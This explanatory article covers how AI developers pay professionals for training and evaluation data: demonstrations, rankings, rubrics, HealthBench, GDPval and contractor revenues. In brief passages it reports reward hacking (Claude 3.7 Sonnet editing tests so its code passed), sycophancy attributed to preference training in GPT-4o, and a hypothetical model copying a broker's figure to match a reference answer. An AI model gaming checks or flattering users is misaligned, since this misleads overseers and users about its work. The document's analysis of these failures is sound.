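# What AI developers' spending on human experts shows about how they expect AI to improve

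## Learning from human examples and learning from trial and error

Companies that build large AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, improve them in two broad ways. They can train a model on examples of good work so that it produces more of the same, or they can let it attempt a task many times and reinforce whatever succeeds. For the first, developers hire doctors, lawyers, scientists and other professionals, mostly through contracting firms, to write worked answers and grade the models' outputs. For the second, they buy or build software for the models to practise in, and professionals do much of that work too. Expert human data means the answers, judgments, scoring criteria and tasks that people with professional or doctoral-level knowledge produce for training or testing AI.

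Some people at these companies expect models to learn more and more from their own experience. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* reports that Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that "continual learning gets solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. Continual learning means that a model goes on learning from its work after release, which current models mostly do not do. Yet spending on human experts keeps rising. Recruiters now offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), citing the news site The Information, reports that Mercor, a contracting firm that supplies OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, billed customers $614 million in the first half of 2026, before paying its experts. That was 70% more than a year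 earlier. Either the forecasts and the purchases conflict, or the experts' work somehow contributes to learning from experience, and telling which requires some knowledge of how training works.

### Four kinds of training

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and each kind of training adjusts them. The first kind, pretraining, uses huge amounts of existing text to make the model better at predicting the next word. For example, the model comes to assign a higher probability to "infection" than to "invoice" after "the patient had a fever, so the doctor suspected an". Developers don't hire experts for this, though experts wrote some of the text. All later training is called post-training, and this is the stage for which developers pay experts.

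The simplest kind of post-training is imitation, which practitioners call supervised fine-tuning. A person writes a worked answer, called a demonstration, and the model trains on it much as it trained on ordinary text. For example, a tax lawyer writes the correct advice on a cross-border inheritance, and training adjusts the model's weights until it would produce something close to that advice. Much of ChatGPT's fluency comes from thousands of workers at firms such as Scale AI and Surge AI who wrote examples of what a helpful assistant would say, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026).

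With preference comparisons, the expert doesn't have to write anything. A cardiologist reads two answers to a question about chest pain and marks the better one, and training then makes answers like the preferred one more likely. Often a second model learns to predict these judgments and is used in place of the person. Training this way teaches a model what people like, and people sometimes like bad answers. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Dylan Patel and AJ (2025) attribute the flattering manner of OpenAI's GPT-4o partly to training on users' preferences.

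Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which the model makes attempts, something scores them, and successful behaviour becomes more likely. Training on preferences is usually RL too, with scores based on what people prefer. The kind of RL that spread after OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024 uses automatic scoring. For example, the model tries to repair a faulty piece of software without being shown the fix, and a program runs tests to check whether the fault is gone.

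The parts of such a set-up have names:

- An environment is the software setting in which the model acts, such as a code repository or a copy of a spreadsheet program.
- A task is one objective within an environment, together with the means of scoring it. "Make a pivot table of revenue by region from this raw data" is a task once there is a reference solution to compare with.
- A grader is the program, model or person that scores an attempt.
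- A rubric is a list of criteria, usually from an expert, against which the grader scores an answer.
- A rollout is one complete attempt by the model at a task.

Barber and Denain gathered views for the research institute Epoch AI from 18 people at environment startups and AI developers. They warn that people use the terms differently and that the line between an environment and a task is unclear. A spreadsheet clone may contain hundreds of tasks, while a code repository often contains only one.

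Rubrics allow automatic scoring in fields where no program can check the answer. OpenAI had more than 260 physicians write them for HealthBench, its test of how models handle medical questions, and a judge model uses them to score each response. Patel and AJ expect rubrics to make RL possible in many other fields, reasoning that developers can train models on whatever they can measure this way.

### How a group of attempts becomes a lesson

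A common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese developer DeepSeek used for its R1 model. The model attempts the same task several times, anywhere from a few rollouts to hundreds, and the grader scores each one. Every rollout then gets credit according to how its score compares with the rest of the group:

credit = (score of this rollout − average score of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

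Suppose the model makes eight rollouts, of which two pass (score 1) and six fail (score 0). The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Subtracting the average from each score and dividing by the standard deviation gives roughly +1.7 for each pass and −0.6 for each failure. Training then makes the steps in the two passes more likely and the steps in the six failures less likely.

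If all eight attempts fail, every score equals the average of 0, so every attempt earns zero credit. If all eight pass, the average is 1 and the credit is again zero. The model learns nothing in either case, because the method works by comparing attempts and these all have the same score.

The difficulty of tasks therefore has to be chosen carefully. Barber and Denain's interviewees mentioned wanting a pass rate of at least 2 or 3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts. At a pass rate of 2%, a group of eight rollouts contains a success only about 15% of the time, while a group of 64 does so about 73% of the time and a group of 128 about 92%. Hard tasks therefore take more computing power, because they need more rollouts. Tasks that are too easy aren't worth keeping either, and one interviewee would discard a task at a pass rate of around 70%. A task with a pass rate of zero may become learnable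 after the model has improved on others, or it may be impossible. One founder wanted a second person to solve such a task blind before trusting it.

Learning by trial and error reinforces whatever scores well, including reward hacking, which is getting a high score without doing what the task's author intended. For instance, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests so that its code would pass.

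One good worked answer can teach a model a step it would never have found by itself, provided somebody knows the step and can write it down. Trial and error can work even when nobody knows how to do the task, but the model has to succeed occasionally.

### The case for experience

That last property attracts David Silver, who worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo at Google DeepMind, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of RL and winner of the Turing Award. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) define experience as data that an agent (a model that takes actions) generates by interacting with its environment. They predict that AI will come to improve mainly through experience, which will "ultimately dwarf the scale of human data used in today's systems".

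"Welcome to the Era of Experience" describes a richer kind of learning than eight attempts at a spreadsheet. Its agents would learn continuously over months or years, act on the world through software and instruments as well as conversation, and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Most importantly, their rewards would come from the consequences of their actions. A health assistant, for example, would learn from its user's resting heart rate and sleep rather than from a doctor's opinion of its advice.

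Silver and Sutton give three reasons why human data should set a ceiling. They think that developers have used up, or soon will use up, most of the sources good enough to improve a strong model. Human text also cannot contain theorems that nobody has proved yet. Their most interesting argument is about judgment. An expert who grades an answer does so before anyone has acted on it, which they call prejudgement. Someone who corrects a recipe without eating the cake can similarly miss faults that tasting would reveal. An agent that trains on such grades cannot discover a strategy that the expert underrates, because the expert will mark it down.

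These arguments do not apply equally to paid experts. A developer with money can make up for a shortage of existing text by commissioning more. But prejudgement limits new data as much as old, because a lawyer paid $400 an hour still cannot reward a legal argument whose merit she does not see.

Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It started from about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated a hundred million more by working with a program that checks proofs, or about a thousand for each human one. Formal proof is especially well suited to this method because the program can check each proof with certainty and very little computation. Both men have since started ventures based on learning from experience. Silver left Google DeepMind to found Ineffable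 Intelligence, Kahn (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind researcher David Silver leaves to found his own AI startup*. Sutton co-founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

### The case for human knowledge

The opposing view is that human knowledge will remain the main source of new skills, because trial and error requires a judgment of each trial. Developers can test code by running it, but they have no such test for a financial analysis or a piece of advertising copy. According to 凤凰网, AI companies have paid professionals billions of dollars in total to write down what good work in those fields consists of. *Echo* (2026) makes the same point about agents already working in open-ended digital settings, which accumulate experience but get no automatic signal of whether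 their actions met the real objective. On this view, agents can't learn from that experience until someone with expertise has judged it.

Imitation is also often the better choice. According to *AI Agent Systems* (2026), it is often the dominant learning signal for agents when good records of expert work exist, such as customer-support playbooks or curated sequences of code repairs, because it avoids unsafe exploration and costs less than RL in settings with many tools. Imitation also works on tasks that the model currently fails every time, where GRPO gets no learning signal.

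Developers' need for experts in other fields depends on how much practice at code and mathematics improves models at everything else. *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026) quotes Chetan Rane, Scale AI's head of product for agents and RL environments, as saying that some generalization happens but that "there are fundamental limitations". If he is right, each profession needs its own tasks, written by somebody who knows the profession. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, goes further and expects millions of people to spend the next decade teaching machines judgment and taste, according to Мінфін's *Стартап Mercor платить понад $1 млн на день експертам у різних галузях* (2026). Both men's companies sell what they predict developers will need. Beren Millidge, technology chief at the model developer Zyphra, has less of a stake in the question.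 In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*, a discussion hosted by Dwarkesh Patel (2026), he thought it unlikely that models would excel only at what people put into a benchmark or an environment, because RL already generalizes to some degree in practice.

Silver and Sutton argue that the world is full of signals that can serve as verdicts, such as profits, exam results and error rates, and that an agent with enough access to the world can learn from them. But many of these signals arrive slowly and only once. A thousand copies of a model can work on the same bug in identical copies of a repository, but they cannot argue the same court case a thousand times, and the judgment may take years. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* uses this to explain why models have improved more slowly at operating ordinary websites than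 at coding, although both are easy to check. It proposes that models learn from their deployed work, which is close to what Silver and Sutton want, so its argument is more a criticism of today's RL than a case for human data. The remaining disagreement is over whether models can get usable verdicts without asking a professional, and how far a skill learned in one field carries over to another.

### Why look at the money

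Developers' statements do not settle this, partly because an executive who wrongly predicts continual learning loses little, and the prediction may please investors in the meantime. A purchase costs the same whether or not the belief behind it was correct. The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on RL environments in a year, and Barber and Denain found that contracts with environment makers often run to six or seven figures a quarter. Developers cannot also spend that money on chips, so these purchases are a commitment, though a short one. 凤凰网, for example, described a Mercor worker whose project halted two days after she joined it.

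The most important purchases, though, are hard to classify as either human data or experience, which makes the spending hard to interpret. For example, a lawyer might spend a day writing one task, which consists of a merger agreement with faults in it, an instruction to find them, and a rubric of twenty criteria. The model makes 64 attempts, a judge model scores them against the rubric, and training reinforces the better ones. The lawyer never shows the model how to do the task. By Silver and Sutton's definition, the attempts are experience because the model produced them by acting. But by their account of reward, the rubric is human prejudgement, which puts a ceiling on the model's performance.

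When an expert writes a task and the model learns by attempting it, it is hard to say whether the model is learning from human data or from experience. The answer shifts again if software tests replace the rubric. In The Decoder's *Richard Sutton says pure generative AI can't do real science*, Sutton counts a successful program run, like a checkmate or a valid proof, as a clear goal that can replace human evaluation. But someone chose the program and wrote the tests. Silver and Sutton concede in a footnote that "experience and human data are not exact opposites", and an AI developer's accounts blur the distinction further, because the lawyer's day appears on a contractor's invoice and the 64 rollouts appear in the bill for computing power.

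## What experts are paid to produce

Developers give professionals several kinds of job, one of which is writing a task and its rubric, as in the example of the lawyer and the merger agreement. The jobs differ in how much of the model's eventual behaviour the expert writes out and how much is left for the model to find. Valuing a company in a spreadsheet is a useful example for comparing them, because it ends in a single number but has many steps where an analyst can go wrong.

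Suppose an analyst receives a folder with a company's accounts and a page of assumptions. The company will produce $120 million of free cash flow next year, meaning the cash left after running costs and investment, and that amount will grow by 3% a year indefinitely. Investors want a return of 9% a year. The company's debts exceed its cash by $400 million, and it has 40 million shares. When a cash flow grows at a steady rate for ever, its value today is next year's amount divided by the gap between the required return and the growth rate:

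value of the business = $120 million ÷ (0.09 − 0.03) = $2,000 million

Subtracting the debt leaves $1,600 million for the shareholders, or $40 a share. A real valuation has far more lines, but a developer can buy the same six products from the analyst who prepares it.

| Product | What the analyst receives | What she delivers | Where it goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | The folder and a request for a valuation | A finished spreadsheet with an explanation | The model trains to imitate it |
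| Preference comparison | Two or more spreadsheets made by models | A ranking from best to worst | A second model learns to predict such rankings and scores later attempts |
| Reference answer | The folder and the request | The share price, $40 | A program compares the model's price with hers |
| Rubric | The folder, the request and perhaps some sample answers | A list of criteria | A judge model scores attempts, in training or in testing |
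| Independent solve | The folder and the request, without the first analyst's answer | Her own share price | The developer keeps, repairs or discards the task |
| Test set | A commission for realistic tasks | Tasks with answers or rubrics | The developer keeps them out of training and uses them to measure models |

### Worked answers and rankings

A demonstration contains everything the model is meant to copy, including the layout of the spreadsheet, the formulas in its cells and the note that explains the price. OpenAI has commissioned financial work that could serve as demonstrations. Fortune (2025) reported that former bankers on OpenAI's Project Mercury submit one financial model a week, with a prompt in simple terms. A reviewer comments on each submission, and the contractor corrects it before it goes into OpenAI's systems. Other demonstrations involve no set task. According to The Information's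 *Researchers Record Their Work So AI Can Do Their Jobs*, some AI researchers record their working days in the hope that future models will learn from their meetings and on-screen decisions.

A preference comparison takes less of the analyst's time than a demonstration. OpenAI used both to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors through the freelance marketplace Upwork and through Scale AI. OpenAI first trained the model on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Contractors then ranked four to nine outputs for each prompt in a set of about 33,000. Ranking nine outputs yields 36 pairs, because each output can be compared with every other.

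From these pairs a second model learned to give every output a score. Its training adjusted the scores to fit the contractors' choices as closely as possible under this rule:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

If answers A and B have equal scores, a person is equally likely to choose either. If A leads by two points, a person would choose A about 88% of the time. OpenAI then used RL to raise the main model's scores on about 31,000 prompts for which nobody had written or ranked an answer. Human judges preferred the outputs of a version with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

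A ranking is not very informative for the valuation, though. An analyst who compares two spreadsheets may prefer the tidier one and miss a formula that points at the wrong cell. Dzieza and Field (2025), in The Verge's *Feeding the machine*, call preferences a crude signal because, even when professionals do the judging, the answers often sound more expert without becoming reliable enough to use.

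### From crowd workers to specialists

OpenAI chose the InstructGPT contractors by testing whether they recognised sensitive content, ranked outputs much as its own researchers did, and wrote careful answers to sensitive prompts. They did not need a professional background. The example answers they wrote were short. For prompts the contractors wrote themselves, half of the answers were 18 tokens (words or pieces of words) long or shorter. Of the 19 contractors who answered a survey, 17 had a university degree and none had a doctorate.

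Three years later OpenAI was asking people with doctorates in biology a very different kind of question. The Information's *Will DeepSeek Hurt Scale AI's Business Model?* printed one in full. The biologist had to summarize the laboratory methods available before August 2024 for measuring how large numbers of regulatory DNA variants affect gene activity. For each method, the biologist had to explain how researchers introduce and identify the variants and what the method's drawbacks are. The last task was to say which method would best suit a study of thousands of disease-associated variants on a budget of under $50,000. At least 300 people answered questions of this kind, at about two hours each, and OpenAI commissioned similar ones in medicine, law, linguistics and physics.

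A contractor without the relevant training could not write such an answer or tell a good one from a bad one. Developers could use general workers to improve models as long as the models made mistakes that any careful reader would notice, but they needed specialists once only a specialist would catch the remaining mistakes.

The change was gradual and began with programming. Semafor reported that as early as 2022, the year of the InstructGPT paper, OpenAI's researchers had asked Turing, a staffing firm, for programmers to complete specific coding tasks. Dzieza and Field report that Scale AI asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers in early 2024. Handshake, which began as a job site for college graduates, is now among the firms that contract with lawyers, doctors and people with doctorates to grade models' answers, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on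 Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*.

However, the size of a firm's network is a poor guide to how many people in it could answer the question about regulatory DNA. Scale AI counts more than 700,000 people with master's degrees, doctorates or college degrees in its workforce, according to a feature excerpted by beSpacific. Seventeen of the 19 InstructGPT contractors in the survey would have met that standard.

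### One answer, many worked examples

An analyst writes much less for a reference answer than for a demonstration. She works out that the shares are worth $40, and the developer stores that number. The model then attempts the valuation, say, 64 times, and a program compares each final price with hers. If 12 attempts arrive at $40, the developer can use the complete record of each one, including every formula and intermediate figure, to train the model, just as it would use demonstrations written by an expert. Alternatively, the developer can use all 64 scores for RL, so that the model also learns from the 52 failures.

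This is a very efficient use of an expert, since the analyst only has to choose the problem and know the answer. Later models can attempt the same valuation again, and each new batch of attempts uses more computing power but no more of her time. The model also writes out the reasoning itself, so it may use a method that she would not have thought of.

But the comparison only looks at the last cell. Imagine that one of the 12 attempts forgot to subtract the debt and also misread the required return as 10.5%:

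$120 million ÷ (0.105 − 0.03) = $1,600 million, and $1,600 million ÷ 40 million shares = $40

The two mistakes cancel exactly, so the program passes the attempt, and training makes both mistakes more likely in future. Mistakes rarely cancel like this, but the model can also reach the right number by a shortcut. If the folder contains a broker's report that puts the shares at $40, the model can copy that figure or adjust the growth rate until the spreadsheet produces it. The program gives these attempts the same credit as a sound valuation.

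One remedy is to test the spreadsheet with different assumptions. If growth falls from 3% to 2%, a correct spreadsheet gives $32.86 a share, while the one with the two cancelling mistakes gives $35.29. A copied price would not change. But somebody has to decide which assumptions to change and work out the correct answer for them. Dzieza and Field quote a similar concern from Aakash Sabharwal, Scale AI's vice-president of engineering, about training models to send email. He says a developer needs to check more of the steps, not only whether the message was sent.

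Mathematicians also sell questions with reference answers. In Reboot's *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, one contributor describes a platform where other mathematicians had to approve every question and its answer, so half of the assigned work was reviewing. Contractors earned nothing for writing a question that the model solved quickly. That rule shifts some of the developer's risk to the contractor, who may spend an hour looking for a hard enough problem and not find one.

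### Checking that somebody else can solve it

A wrong or ambiguous reference answer does more harm than a mistake in a single demonstration, because it misgrades every attempt at the task. Developers can guard against this by having a second analyst solve the task from the same folder without seeing the first analyst's answer.

Suppose the page of assumptions lists only "free cash flow: $120 million". The first analyst assumed this was next year's figure. Her colleague assumes it is last year's, adds 3% growth before dividing, and gets $41.50. Neither has made a mistake, but a program that accepts only $40 would reject every attempt based on the colleague's reading. The developer can fix the task by adding the words "next year". If the colleague hadn't also solved the task, the developer might have mistaken its ambiguity for difficulty.

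The developer need not train the model on the second analyst's spreadsheet. It is mainly paying for a decision about whether the task is fit to use, which can take as much expert time as the original answer. This decision is most valuable for tasks that the model always fails.

A cheaper alternative is to have other professionals read the task without solving it from scratch. For *PhysicianBench* (2026), a test in which models work with electronic health records, a panel of 11 physicians reviewed all 100 tasks over several rounds. They saw the text before and after each proposed edit and approved or rejected each one separately. Someone who only reads a task can still miss a gap that would stop a person trying to solve it.

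### Writing rubrics, and the case of HealthBench

Where a task has no single right answer, or where the steps matter as much as the result, developers ask for a rubric. One for the valuation might include these criteria:

- The spreadsheet subtracts $400 million of net debt before dividing by the number of shares.
- The required return is 9%.
- Changing the growth rate on the assumptions page changes the share price.
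- The note warns that a small change in the growth rate would alter the price considerably.
- The broker's estimate does not appear among the inputs.

The attempt with two cancelling mistakes would fail the first two. A rubric also gives partial credit, an advantage that Kim (2026) points out in *Mercor*, a profile of the company for the investment firm Contrary. Even if none of the 64 attempts arrives at $40, their rubric scores will probably differ, so RL can reinforce the better attempts.

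Good criteria are difficult to write. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) includes rules for writing them, which were given to a language model but would suit a person equally well. Each criterion must have a yes-or-no answer and cite actual values, so "correctly cites creatinine as 0.9 mg/dL" is acceptable but "mentions the creatinine value" is not. At least one criterion must concern reasoning or a recommendation. If experts could dispute a conclusion, the rubric should score the reasoning that led to it. Applying this last rule takes expertise, because the writer has to know which conclusions other experts would dispute.

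People who write rubrics told Dzieza and Field that it is not unusual to spend ten hours or more on one. Sources in the data industry told them that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run. At ten hours each, 10,000 rubrics would take 100,000 hours, or about a year of full-time work for 50 people. Before anyone writes criteria, someone has to map the profession. For consulting, Brendan Foody of Mercor described listing the industries a firm serves, then the kinds of consulting it does in each, then the kinds of report that each requires.

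Developers disclose little about the rubrics they train on, so the best-documented example is a test, OpenAI's HealthBench. The 262 physicians who worked on it came from 60 countries, according to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025). *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Models generated most of the conversations. In one, a user asks about an unresponsive neighbour. A reply earns credit for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and is graded on 16 further criteria. Credit on one criterion can make up for a failure on another, so a reply that omits the defibrillator may still score well.

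Much of the physicians' work was to anticipate bad advice. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used HealthBench's rubrics to grade 3,474 of Google's AI-written search summaries, and about 30% of the 41,180 criteria it used described content to avoid. About 85% of the criteria applied to only one conversation, and the rest came from a shared list that covers matters such as whether a reply refers an emergency to the proper service. A second set of 5,000 conversations would therefore require nearly as much work from physicians as the first.

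### Test sets, and the case of GDPval

Professionals also write tasks for tests, which developers use to decide whether a model has improved and where it is still weak. The tasks must stay out of training, or a high score may only show that the model has seen the answers. Contracting firms also have a commercial interest in tests. Dzieza and Field report that Scale AI sells evaluations partly in the hope that customers will discover which data their models lack and buy it from Scale. Mercor publishes its own test, APEX, for banking, consulting, law and medicine. According to Kim, about 100 experts developed the first version, which had 200 cases with an average of 29 criteria each.

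OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of work. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 for each of 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US economic output. The people who wrote the tasks had worked in their occupations for 14 years on average, and fewer than one in ten applicants were accepted. Each task consists of a request, usually with reference files, and the finished work that the professional produced in response. Half of the tasks took a professional four hours or less, but some took weeks.

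Every task then went through at least three human reviews, and five on average. One reviewer checked that the task met the project's requirements. Another, from the same occupation, judged whether it was typical of the job and whether a colleague could do it with the material provided. A third worked with the author until the task was good enough. OpenAI's models also screened submissions, for example by flagging tasks that seemed to take only five minutes, but authors could disregard the models' comments.

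OpenAI had professionals grade work on a subset of 220 tasks. The graders saw the request and several unlabelled pieces of work, one of them by a human expert, and ranked the pieces by preference. Each comparison took more than an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times, and three graders judged each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. The best model in the 2025 study, Claude Opus 4.1, matched or beat the expert's work in 47.6% of comparisons.

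In a smaller experiment, OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their original length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the files, and GPT-5 performed worse. Working out what the task is and which information matters is part of a professional's job, and in the original requests the task writers had already done this for the model.

HealthBench and GDPval are evaluations, so they are only indirect evidence about training data. Their formats carry over easily to training. A judge model can apply a medical rubric to rollouts just as it does in a test, and a GDPval author's finished work could serve as a demonstration. But training tasks may be checked less carefully, because a developer has good reason to pay for five reviews of a task that outsiders will inspect, and less reason to do so for each of many thousands of training tasks.

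### Keeping up the quality of expert work

Contracting firms first check who their experts are. At Mercor, an AI voice agent interviews each candidate by video for about 20 minutes, asking about their résumé and following up on their answers. Candidates can take the interview up to three times. Kim writes that those who get onto a project must then prove their identity and pass a background check. Applicants to Project Mercury spoke to a chatbot, answered questions on financial statements and built a test model, with almost no human contact. GDPval's experts had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz after training.

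These checks show that somebody could do the work, but competent people disagree about what counts as good work. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgments by 186 of the HealthBench physicians on whether a reply met a criterion. Physicians who graded the same reply against the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and most cases had only two graders. Very little of the disagreement came from unusually strict or lenient physicians. Differences between physicians accounted for 2.4% of the variation in the marks, and removing seven outliers' votes lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

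More selective hiring would therefore have achieved little, though better-written cases might do somewhat more. The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when a conversation lacked important context or was ambiguously phrased as when nothing was uncertain, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. But missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation. Most of the disagreement depended on the particular case in ways that Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict.

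GDPval's graders agreed with one another 71% of the time, which isn't very high given that two people choosing winners by coin toss would agree half the time. The InstructGPT contractors, who judged short answers and had no professional qualifications, agreed about 73% of the time. The two figures are not strictly comparable, but they don't suggest that specialists agree more easily than general workers. When Patwardhan and colleagues had other professionals re-examine work on which GPT-5 had lost to a human, about 23% of the new ratings favored the model's version. Graders also agreed less about stronger models, whose work was harder to tell apart from a professional's. So as models improve, one expert's preference becomes a less reliable guide for training, and a developer needs more graders per comparison to get the same information.

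Disagreement among people also makes it hard to know how good an automatic grader is. OpenAI's grader for GDPval agreed with professionals 66% of the time, only five percentage points less than professionals agreed with each other. HealthBench's grader matched physicians about as well as physicians matched one another. These results may be a reasonable basis for replacing expensive human graders with a cheap automatic one, but they do not show which is right when the two disagree.

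Contractors may also secretly have a chatbot do the work. The developer would then pay professional rates for text it could have generated itself, and would receive a model's typical errors labelled as expert judgment. An interview at the start cannot prevent this, particularly as Mercor lets candidates reuse a successful interview for other suitable projects. Style offers some clues. OpenAI warned that GDPval's graders might recognise its own models by their frequent dashes and Claude by its use of the first person. But contractors can edit out such habits, and some people write that way without a chatbot.

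Refusing to pay for questions that the model can already answer partly protects developers from experts who copy a chatbot's answers. If a mathematician copies an answer from a model that fails the question, the answer will be wrong, and a reviewer may notice. Copying is harder to detect in rankings, because a chatbot's opinion looks just like the contractor's own. Having a second analyst solve the problem independently helps only if that analyst does the calculations herself. If both analysts put the ambiguous valuation to the same chatbot, they may both report $41.50, and the developer will take their agreement as confirmation.

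## How fast spending on experts has grown

AI developers rarely publish what they spend on experts, and outsiders' estimates are rough. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) puts spending on labelled data at about $1 billion a year for each leading developer. *Feeding the machine* reports guesses from investors and industry insiders of more than $10 billion for the whole industry in 2025, most of it from about five companies. At $1 billion each, five companies would spend only about half that total.

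Spending is easier to trace through the firms that supply the experts, because reporters and investors have seen some of their sales figures. Gross revenue is what a firm billed its customers over a stated period, before paying its experts. A run rate is one month's or quarter's billing scaled up to a year. A firm that bills $5 million in January and $50 million in June has a June run rate of $600 million, although it has billed far less so far. A forecast is what the firm expects to bill, and the figure usually comes from what it tells people it hopes to raise money from. News reports often call all three "revenue", which makes growth look faster or slower than it was.

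### Scale AI and Surge AI

Scale AI told Forbes that it took in $870 million in 2024 and just under $1 billion in 2025 (*Inside Scale AI’s Business After Meta’s Bombshell $14 Billion Deal*, 2026). *The Little-Known Startup That Has Surged Past Scale AI* (Palazzolo and Weinberg, June 2025) reported that Surge AI had overtaken Scale without any outside investors. Surge's 2024 revenue was over $1 billion according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI with $1B+ revenue* (2025), and $1.2 billion according to Wikipedia's *Surge AI*. Moreau's *Edwin Chen’s Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (2026) gives $1.4 billion for 2025, but that figure is weakly sourced.

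Some accounts put Scale's 2024 revenue at more than $1.4 billion instead of $870 million. The higher figure is hard to believe because Scale told Forbes that it has brought in $2.5 billion in its entire history. If it brought in $1.4 billion in 2024 and nearly $1 billion in 2025, only about $100 million is left for the eight years before, when Scale was already supplying OpenAI. With $870 million for 2024, more than $600 million is left. The higher figure may be a run rate, or someone may have confused it with Surge's total for 2025.

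In June 2025 Meta bought 49% of Scale for about $14 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. This gave Meta's competitors reason to leave Scale, because orders for training data reveal what a developer is working on. OpenAI stopped using Scale, according to TBPN Digest, and Buteau's *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI* cites a Reuters report that Google planned to do the same.

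Scale's revenue still rose by about 15% that year. But its new chief executive, Jason Droege, moved investment from data labelling towards building AI applications for government bodies and companies such as Ernst & Young and Cisco. AI developers may therefore have paid Scale less for experts even though its total revenue grew.

### Mercor and Handshake

*揭秘Mercor* (周一笑, 2026) reports that Mercor's first customer, in 2023, paid it $500 a week for an engineer in India, and Mercor kept about 30%. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's revenue run rate was $1 million at the end of that year and $34.6 million a year later. AllMind puts it at $75 million in February 2025 and nearly $450 million when Mercor was negotiating its next funding round, which closed that October. Forbes Hrvatska's *S 22 godine osnovali startup i postali milijarderi* puts it already above $1 billion in September.

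Handshake entered the business later and grew even faster. Two people familiar with its finances told The Information that its run rate from AI training had grown from $5–10 million to nearly $1 billion in about a year. None of this reporting includes a revenue figure for the staffing firm Turing.

| Firm | Date or period | Amount | Kind of figure | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale AI | 2024 | $870 million | Revenue for the year | The company, to Forbes |
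| Scale AI | 2024 | Over $1.4 billion | Unclear, doubtful | Unattributed |
| Scale AI | 2025 | Just under $1 billion | Revenue for the year | The company, to Forbes |
| Surge AI | 2024 | Over $1 billion | Revenue for the year | TBPN Digest |
| Surge AI | 2024 | $1.2 billion | Revenue for the year | Wikipedia |
| Surge AI | 2025 | $1.4 billion | Revenue for the year | Moreau |
| Mercor | End of 2023 | $1 million | Run rate | Sacra |
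| Mercor | End of 2024 | $34.6 million | Run rate | Sacra |
| Mercor | February 2025 | $75 million | Run rate | AllMind |
| Mercor | March 2025 | $100 million | Run rate | AllMind |
| Mercor | Before October 2025 | Nearly $450 million | Run rate | AllMind |
| Mercor | September 2025 | Over $1 billion | Run rate | Forbes Hrvatska |
| Mercor | 2025 | About $360 million | Gross revenue, by calculation | From figures in The Information |
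| Mercor | End of 2025 | $760 million | Run rate | Sacra |
| Mercor | January to June 2026 | $614 million | Gross revenue | The Information |
| Mercor | June 2026 | $2 billion | Run rate | 茄子, citing The Information |
| Mercor | End of October 2026 | $3 billion | Run rate, estimated | Sacra |
| Mercor | End of 2026 | $2.8 billion | Run rate, forecast in mid-2026 | 茄子, citing The Information |
| Handshake | About a year before the last Handshake figure | $5 million to $10 million | Run rate | The Information |
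| Handshake | January 2026 | $550 million | Run rate | The Information |
| Handshake | Later in 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Run rate | The Information |
| Turing | 2023 to 2026 | No figure | None | None |

### Checking Mercor's growth

Mercor is the best-documented of these firms, because The Information saw its financial documents. They show that its $614 million for the first half of 2026 was 70% more than it billed in the whole of 2025. In 茄子's Chinese account of the same documents, the 70% became growth on the year before, as though Mercor had billed about $360 million in the first half of 2025 alone. In fact it took all of 2025 to bill that much:

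$614 million ÷ 1.7 = $361 million

Mercor's revenue grew by far more than 70% from the first half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. No report gives revenue for the first half of 2025, but it can be estimated from the run rates. Suppose monthly billing grew at a steady percentage from each reported run rate to the next, and reached the $450 million run rate in September. Mercor would then have billed about $60 million in the first half of 2025 and $250 million in the second. This total is $50 million less than the documents imply. If all of the missing $50 million belonged to the first half, revenue grew five- to sixfold over the following year. If none of it did, revenue grew about tenfold.

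The same documents cast doubt on whether Mercor's run rate passed $1 billion in September 2025 and stayed there. At that rate, Mercor would have billed $83 million a month, or $333 million from September to December, leaving $28 million for the first eight months of the year. It would have billed more than that from March to August even without growing after March. Perhaps September was an exceptional month.

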